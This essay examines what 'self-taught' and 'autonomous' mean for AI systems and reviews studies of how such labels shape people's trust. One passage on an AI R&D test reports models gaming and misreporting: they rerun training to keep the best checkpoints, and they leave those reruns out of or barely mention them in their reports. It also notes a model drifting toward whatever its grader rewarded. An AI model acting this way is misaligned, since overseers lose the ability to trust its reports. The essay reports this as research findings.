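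| Self-play pretraining | No | They designed the programming language, and the generator wrote the programs | Only broadly | The researchers, through the rewards |

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has the strongest claim to being self-taught. It started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and played against itself, using no human games. The training program adjusted its network to predict who would win and which moves a search through possible continuations would favour. But people chose the game, and its rules define winning, so AlphaZero could not choose a different goal, such as playing for draws.

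DeepSeek-R1-Zero has a similar name but is less self-taught, because it began as a pretrained model and practised on problems that people supplied. "Self-taught" describes its habit of going back over its work better than it describes its knowledge of mathematics.

The self-play pretraining by Cowsik and colleagues resembles AlphaZero more closely, because both networks started untrained and one, the generator, wrote the other's training material. The generator produced the Fibonacci numbers without being told to, although the researchers chose its reward.

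None of these systems chose its own goal. A model can develop a goal that its developers didn't intend, as OpenAI's o3 seems to have done when it became more responsive to whatever its grader rewarded. But the rewards produced that change, so o3 didn't choose the goal.

### The claim that a model taught itself Bengali

In April 2023, CBS's *60 Minutes* reported that a Google language model had learned a language by itself. According to The Daily Beast, correspondent Scott Pelley said the model "adapted on its own" after a prompt in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". The model was PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

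PaLM's training text included Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed to Google's own paper on the model, which put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. The Daily Beast gave a figure of roughly 194 million tokens, which is 0.025% of PaLM's 780 billion, so the two reports agree apart from rounding. Though the share is tiny, it is equivalent to more than 1,900 novels in Bengali, assuming 100,000 tokens per novel.

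Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made the narrower claim at a conference in 2022 that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". A model could in principle learn two languages, and how they correspond, from separate texts, which would be more impressive than learning from translations.

Pichai's claim also appears to be wrong. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training data for translations between English and 44 other languages. One program tagged the language of each token to find passages containing both English and another language. A second converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired sentences across the two languages when their lists were similar enough. After further filtering, about 30 million translated pairs remained, including 43,046 for Bengali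 and English.

These counts are estimates, and the tools probably work less well for Bengali than for French. In a check of 100 passages that the first program had identified as mixing English and French, five were errors. The researchers also trained a French–English translation system on 3.3 million of the pairs they found. It did nearly as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection, so most of the French matches must have been real translations. There was no similar check for Bengali, but Pichai's "never" would be false even if most of the 43,046 pairs were wrong. In two cases, the label "Bengali:" came just before the translation, as it might in a prompt.

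Google answered the criticism with an even narrower claim. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never said PaLM wasn't trained on Bengali, only that it hadn't been trained to translate or to answer questions. This is defensible if "trained to" means that someone set out to teach the skill, because nobody seems to have put translations in the training data for that purpose. Across the 44 languages, the number of passages containing translations was closely correlated (0.94) with the number of passages in that language alone. A developer who adds Bengali web pages will therefore probably add some translations without meaning to.

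Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translations to find out how much they matter. The table shows average scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without worked examples. The scores measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
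| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Passages with translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training text, but the smaller model's score fell by more than half when they were removed. The larger model depended on them much less and could translate a little even after training on text that was supposed to be entirely English. That ability was limited to languages in the Latin alphabet and may have come partly from foreign text that the filters missed. Neither model could translate much from languages with as little data as Bengali, so the experiment can't show how the full PaLM learned Bengali.

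It is still surprising that PaLM learned to translate Bengali from so few translated pairs. It had about 150 times as many for French, and developers of ordinary translation systems often use millions. The model presumably drew on untranslated Bengali text and on what it had learned from other languages, but it did this during pretraining, before anyone typed a prompt.

On the programme, the Google vice president James Manyika said that after a small amount of prompting in Bengali, the model could "translate all of Bengali". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Prompting can make a large difference. When Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate into Bengali using the English names of the languages, it answered in Bengali only 66.5% of the time. When they wrote each name in its own language, the share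 rose to 99.5% and the quality score rose from 27.8 to 43.5 out of 100. The weights were the same both times, so the better prompt brought out more of an ability the model already had, which someone watching a demonstration could easily mistake for learning.

### "Self-learning" as an argument for understanding

In *Understanding AI*, the philosopher Lyre (2024) gives self-learning a larger role. He argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense, and he distinguishes three ways a system's words can have meaning. Functional grounding comes from how words relate to one another, much as a bishop in chess gets its meaning from how it moves. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community that uses the language. Causal grounding comes from contact with the things words refer to.

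Lyre thinks language models have a reasonable amount of functional grounding and a little social grounding. He thinks their causal grounding is indirect, because it comes through text written by people who have seen the world. A model trained on that text recovers some of the world's structure. For example, he cites a study showing that models trained only on text represent colours in a way that partly matches how people perceive them.

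Lyre uses chess to introduce self-learning. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied largely on built-in rules of thumb and a vast search through possible moves. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, built its own model of the game through self-play. Lyre argues that the pieces therefore have meaning for MuZero, and he also describes the pretraining of language models as self-learning.

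*Do LMMs really train themselves?*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, argues that Lyre has read too much into "self". If self-learning by definition extracts causal structure, he can't use it to prove that language models have extracted any without circular reasoning. If it only means predicting hidden words, it is one more optimization technique, and Lyre needs a separate reason to think it produces meaning.

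The post also recounts a discussion after a talk, in which Lyre seemed to believe that the model adjusts its own learning goal. That would be a mistake. In training with hidden words, a program hides words at random, at a rate that people set. In next-token prediction, the target is always the next token. But Lyre doesn't make this claim in the paper, so this part of the criticism applies only to the conversation.

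The author also goes too far in comparing the rate at which words are hidden to Deep Blue's rules of thumb. Those rules contained human knowledge about chess, whereas the rate contains no information about English.

The circularity objection is stronger, but it applies more to Lyre's wording than to his conclusion, because his evidence about colours would be just as good if people had labelled every word by hand. He also calls both MuZero and language models "self-learning", but MuZero produced the games it learned from, while a language model has indirect contact with the world only because people wrote its training text. Lyre's case for causal grounding therefore depends on the model not being self-taught in the way MuZero was.

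### Three senses of "autonomous"

"Autonomous" can mean that a system acts without step-by-step instructions, that it learns without human data, or that it sets its own aims. AlphaZero learned without human data, but it only played the game it was given. A coding agent may work for a day without further instructions, although it learned nearly everything from human text. Neither system sets its own aims, which is often what people mean when they call a person autonomous.

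Autonomy has a much weaker meaning in EU law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can qualify even if a person has to type in every request, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. A chatbot that waits for someone to ask about antibiotics therefore meets this part of the definition.

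The Act doesn't require a system to learn without human data or to choose its objectives. Its preamble uses "self-learning" to mean a system's ability to change while in use, which the definition treats as optional. An assistant whose weights stay fixed during use would not be self-learning in that sense, however it was pretrained.

A model that designed its successors' training would be autonomous in a much stronger sense. Researchers have begun to test whether current models can do this, though people still choose the problem, the measure of success and the budget. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, but no internet access, and asked them to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method that neither model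 had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human researchers' improvement. It also made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding gains from chance, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Sol seems to have copied existing methods rather than invented one. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report entirely. An agent that works without instructions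 may therefore still need someone to check everything it reports.

The test used only one human method for comparison, and a published method is a success almost by definition. Many human teams with the same budget might not have matched it either. But a lack of ideas was not the only problem, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data, still did not fully match its result.

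A broader test from Scale AI points the same way. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, report results for 13 models on 45 research tasks, from choosing training data to designing a model's architecture. Each agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor to improve it. A hidden test then measures:

share of the gap closed = (agent's score − starting score) / (best possible score − starting score)

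If the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 points between the starting score and 100%, closing 71% of the gap. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. The best possible score is a theoretical limit that may be out of anyone's reach, so this figure doesn't mean the model did 29.7% as well as a human researcher.

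Progress is fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9% of the gap. The models did better at post-training and at making systems run efficiently than at pretraining, where none closed more than 6.2% on average. They also failed for reasons that had little to do with technical knowledge, such as stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or taking shortcuts.

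## How these words affect what people expect

An agent that omits failed runs from its report needs checking, whatever people call it. Calling it "autonomous" or "self-taught" could do harm if the word made users check less. For that to happen, the word would have to change how people think the system works, and that belief would have to make them expect it to be right more often and therefore accept more of its answers. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but mostly with other words and with systems simpler than language models.

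### What people already believe

*How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses published data from a survey of 2,301 American adults, which the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% said by reading huge amounts of text. A third said programmers wrote rules for writing, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. That last answer counted as wrong, although it is a fair, if exaggerated, description of supervised fine-tuning.

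People did worse when asked what a chatbot does when it gets a question. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, at 27% and 44%. The analysis suggests that people who think chatbots use a database will trust the answers too much. That is plausible, because a database of exact answers sounds reliable, but the analysis doesn't compare how much people with different beliefs trust chatbots.

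Another survey suggests that many people expect mistakes even if they don't know what causes them. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 53% had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. In the Searchlight data, only 51% knew what it means for an AI to hallucinate, probably because many people know about the errors without knowing the term. Only 40% of people in Eom and colleagues' survey said they knew what others mean by "hallucinating".

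Before asking about AI, the October survey also gave people a description saying that machines can "learn" and that some therefore "can do what they need to do without human supervision". After reading this, only 22% agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 53% disagreed. About 42% agreed that it can only do what humans tell it to do. Everyone read the same description, so we can't tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

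Neither survey included a question about how often a chatbot is right. Someone who agrees that an answer might be wrong could expect one error in ten answers or one in a thousand.

### One system under ten names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, directly tested the first two links of the chain. They gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for a decision-making system, such as "computer program", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", with no other information. The term made a large difference to what people imagined. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more complex than "computer", less controllable than "computer program", more capable than "machine learning", and more humanlike than most of the other terms.

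The same people then rated how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, including medical diagnosis and weather forecasting. The term made no significant difference to these ratings, even though people thought an "artificial intelligence" had more potential. On a five-point scale, "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" differed by only 0.02 points. Langer and colleagues point out that the comparison with humans may have hidden an effect, because people may have treated every term as "not a human".

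In a second study, 622 people read about a manager or a system making a decision at work. People trusted an "algorithm" more than an "artificial intelligence", even though the first study had found that "artificial intelligence" sounds more capable. The effect of a name also depended on the task. Of all the names for the system, "sophisticated statistical model" got the highest trust ratings when the system evaluated employees and the lowest when it assigned them maintenance work.

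*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between beliefs and behaviour. Participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models have mental capacities such as intentions. A follow-up study found the same effect on beliefs, but mixed effects on how much people relied on a model's factual answers.

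### The word "learning"

The strongest effects come from telling people that a system learns. This seems to work because people doubt that machines can. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, asked 200 people how well humans and algorithms can learn while doing a task. On a seven-point scale, they rated humans 5.8 and algorithms 4.6 for recommending medical treatment. The gap was smaller for judging personality (5.5 and 4.7). People who think an algorithm can't learn may take a mistake as a sign that it is permanently faulty.

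In one of their experiments, 200 people had to estimate the quality of an artwork and could leave the estimate to software. 43.6% did so when the researchers called the software an "algorithm", compared with 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". Nobody was told how accurate it was, so the difference came from the two extra words. But the decision hardly mattered, because an estimate close to an art curator's won only ten cents.

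Another experiment compared the effect of learning with the effect of a record of accuracy alone. People chose either a psychologist or an algorithm to judge someone's personality, and could earn a bonus if they chose the accurate one.

| What people knew about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| 80% of its judgements were correct | 50.5% |
| It had improved from 60% to 80% over a year | 66.3% |

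The record of accuracy raised the share by 24 points, and the evidence of improvement added another 16. It may have been sensible to trust the improving algorithm more. People saw accuracy figures of 60% for the first three months, 70% for the first six and 80% for the whole year. If these are running totals and the workload was steady, the algorithm got 90% right in the second half of the year, which is better than a constant 80%.

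*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports a similar effect in financial and healthcare tasks. In five studies with 1,167 participants, people used algorithms with a "learning" label more than algorithms without one. Once the advice was accurate enough, further improvements increased use of the labelled algorithms more than use of the unlabelled ones. People therefore still responded to how good the advice was, rather than relying on the label alone.

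### Seeing a system improve

People can also notice learning without being told about it. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, had 452 people forecast the number of calls to a call centre, with advice from either "prediction software" or an industry expert. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

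If someone guesses 5,000 calls, sees the software predict 6,000 and then settles on 5,636, the weight is 63.6%. A weight of 0% means the person ignored the advice, and 100% means they adopted it completely.

Some people saw the software's forecasts in eight practice rounds before the one that counted. In one version, the software's error stayed around 5.5%. In the other, it fell from 12% to 4.5%, for a slightly worse average of 6.3%. Both versions had the same error in the last practice round.

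| Experience with the advisor | Weight given to software | Weight given to the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Eight rounds without improvement | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Eight rounds with improvement | 63.6% | 54.9% |

People relied much more on the software that improved, even though its average was worse. This was also reasonable, because they were forecasting the next round, and recent performance is a better guide to that than an average. But they relied most on software they had never seen at work. If the same is true of chatbots, a new user may be more likely to rely on one too much than someone who has watched one make mistakes.

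These experiments are about systems that get better with use, which most assistants don't. In one study, Reich and colleagues told people that a matchmaking algorithm learned more "with each mistake", but an assistant can't do this if its weights stay fixed during use. "Self-taught" describes how a system was trained, but someone might think it means the system is still learning.

### Learning and autonomy have different effects

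"Self-taught" suggests that a system can learn and that it did so without help. Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) tested related ideas separately in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*. In an experiment with 592 people about electricity tariffs that change over time, they described an AI system's learning ability and its autonomy in positive or negative terms while keeping the facts the same.

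A positive description of learning ability increased trust, which accounted for the effect on reliance. A positive description of autonomy reduced reliance, and trust did not explain why. Perhaps people who are told that a system acts by itself want to keep more control over their electricity bill, though this is a guess.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how the word "self-taught" affects people, and it suggests that the word could make them think better or worse of a system. "Learns" may make a system sound able to overcome its mistakes, while "by itself" may make it sound out of control. The effect may also differ between a system that chooses someone's electricity tariff and one that answers a question about a cold.

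### Human-like descriptions that made little difference

Critics often object to describing AI as if it were a person because they expect this to make people trust it too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 people and 16 fictional products, such as a language tutor and a self-driving lorry. Participants saw two products of the same kind, one described in human-like terms and one in plain terms, and chose the one they would trust more.

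Asked which product they would trust for themselves, people picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%), which was not a statistically significant difference from an even split. In the first of two studies, people picked products described as thinking or knowing 56.5% of the time, but this probably had more to do with the products, which were recommendation systems and personal assistants, than with that kind of language. When the second study described the same products with a different kind of human-like language, people still picked them 55.0% of the time. They picked other products described as thinking or knowing only 49.8% of the time.

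Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, gave 280 Italians a text to read before they rated six uses of AI. One text told the history of AI, another described its technical abilities, and the third was a recipe for tiramisu. Neither AI text significantly increased trust compared with the recipe. The AI's purpose mattered more, and people trusted AI most in insurance, less in medicine and least in personal relationships. Because the texts were about AI in general, the study is weak evidence about how a company's description of its own product affects trust.

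Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with language models, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions. One said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages, people answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The analysis covered 815 people who had passed a reading test, including 97 who read articles about the dangers of AI.

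An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't give evidence that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if wording has no effect / probability of the data if it has one

A value of 5 means that the results are five times more probable if the wording makes no difference than if it does. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on whether people expect AI to match human teachers.

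The articles about danger, in contrast, clearly made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. So reading for less than an hour can change opinions, but what a text says about AI seems to matter more than whether it says AI "thinks". The researchers caution that small effects could build up over years of exposure. They didn't ask participants how often a language model's answers are correct, so the study can't rule out an effect on how reliable people expect these models to be.

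### Why the results differ

| Study | What differed | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reich and colleagues, artwork | "Machine learning" before "algorithm" | Letting software make an estimate | Large increase |
| Berger and colleagues | Visible improvement | Weight given to advice | Large increase |
| Strunk and colleagues | Positive or negative account of learning and autonomy | Trust and reliance | Learning raised trust, autonomy lowered reliance |
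| Langer and colleagues | Name of the system | Performance compared with humans | None found |
| Langer and colleagues | Name of the system | Trust and fairness | Depended on the task |
| Inie and colleagues | Human-like language | Choice between two products | None overall |
| Guidi and colleagues | General text about AI | Trust in six uses | None found |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like language | Opinions about AI | Little or none |

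The table suggests that words matter more when they give people information relevant to the decision. "Learning" addresses the doubt that an algorithm will keep making the same mistakes, while "thinks" gives people little information about whether an answer will be right.

The measures also differ, and the largest effects are on a single decision about one system, often made with no other information. Opinions about jobs or society draw on years of news and experience, which a few words are unlikely to outweigh. The products that Inie and colleagues invented also differed in obvious ways, and people who explained their choices often mentioned the stakes. For example, one participant trusted AI more with transporting goods than with transporting people.

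The effect of labels may also change over time. The experiments by Reich and colleagues and Berger and colleagues took place before ChatGPT, when fewer people had used a system like it. A label probably has less influence on someone who has already caught a chatbot making things up, but nobody has repeated the artwork experiment with current chatbot users.

### How an answer sounds

A chatbot's answers may shape what its users expect more than any description of the system does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

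The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its answer, so that explanations of low-probability answers expressed uncertainty. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is better evidence about expected reliability than any of the experiments on labels, because it compares people's estimates with how often the model was right. Matching wording to confidence could also be a practical remedy, provided that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. Post-training can make that calibration worse.

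### Who gets the blame

Words can also affect whom people hold responsible when an answer is wrong. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put patients in hospital. One version described the AI as the one acting, and the other described it as a tool. Students who read the first version held the company less responsible, and those among them with little experience of AI also held the AI more responsible.

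The evidence is weak, because the two groups' average ratings hardly differed and the effects appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for experience. In both versions, students blamed the company most. But the finding is relevant to "self-taught", because a sentence such as "the model taught itself medicine" presents the model as the teacher and leaves out the people who chose its training text and decided to release it.

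### When a name is a safety problem

A driver-assistance system's name can lead people to think it needs less supervision than it does. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems, telling them only the names. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. One of the other systems, General Motors' "Super Cruise", was designed for hands-free driving on some roads.

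This is a clearer link between a name and a risky expectation than anyone has shown for "self-taught". But the name isn't the only cause, because many drivers had probably already heard of Autopilot and seen videos of people using it.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading and broke state law. The department gave Tesla time to make changes. In February 2026, it said Tesla had stopped using the term to market its cars in the state and would keep its licence to sell them. Tesla had earlier renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". "Supervised" in that name means that the driver must watch the road, and does not refer to labelled training data.

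American regulators have also applied general rules against deceptive advertising to AI. The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of selling "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said the detector was 53% accurate in a test on general text. Both cases concerned claims about what a product could do. A company that called its chatbot "self-taught" would be harder to challenge, because the word has a defensible technical meaning and isn't a claim of any particular accuracy.

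### The missing test of "self-taught"

None of these experiments compared a language model called "self-taught" with the same model described another way. Their results suggest that "self-taught" could increase trust, as "learning" did, or reduce reliance, as "autonomy" did. Neither result shows what would happen with an assistant people already use.

A direct test would give two groups of people the same answers from the same model. Researchers would tell one group that the model "taught itself" and the other that it "learned to predict text that people wrote, and people then trained it to answer questions". They would ask each person how the model works and how many of its next 100 answers will be right, then record which answers the person accepts. This would test, in the same people, whether the wording affects their beliefs about how the model works, whether those beliefs affect how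 accurate they expect it to be, and whether that expectation affects which answers they accept.

It would also have to count right and wrong answers separately. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers are right. One group accepts 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while the group that heard "self-taught" accepts 75 right and 15 wrong. The word has increased reliance, but whether it has done harm depends on the questions. Accepting five more wrong answers to get five more right ones could easily be worthwhile in a pub quiz, but probably not when the questions are about drug interactions.
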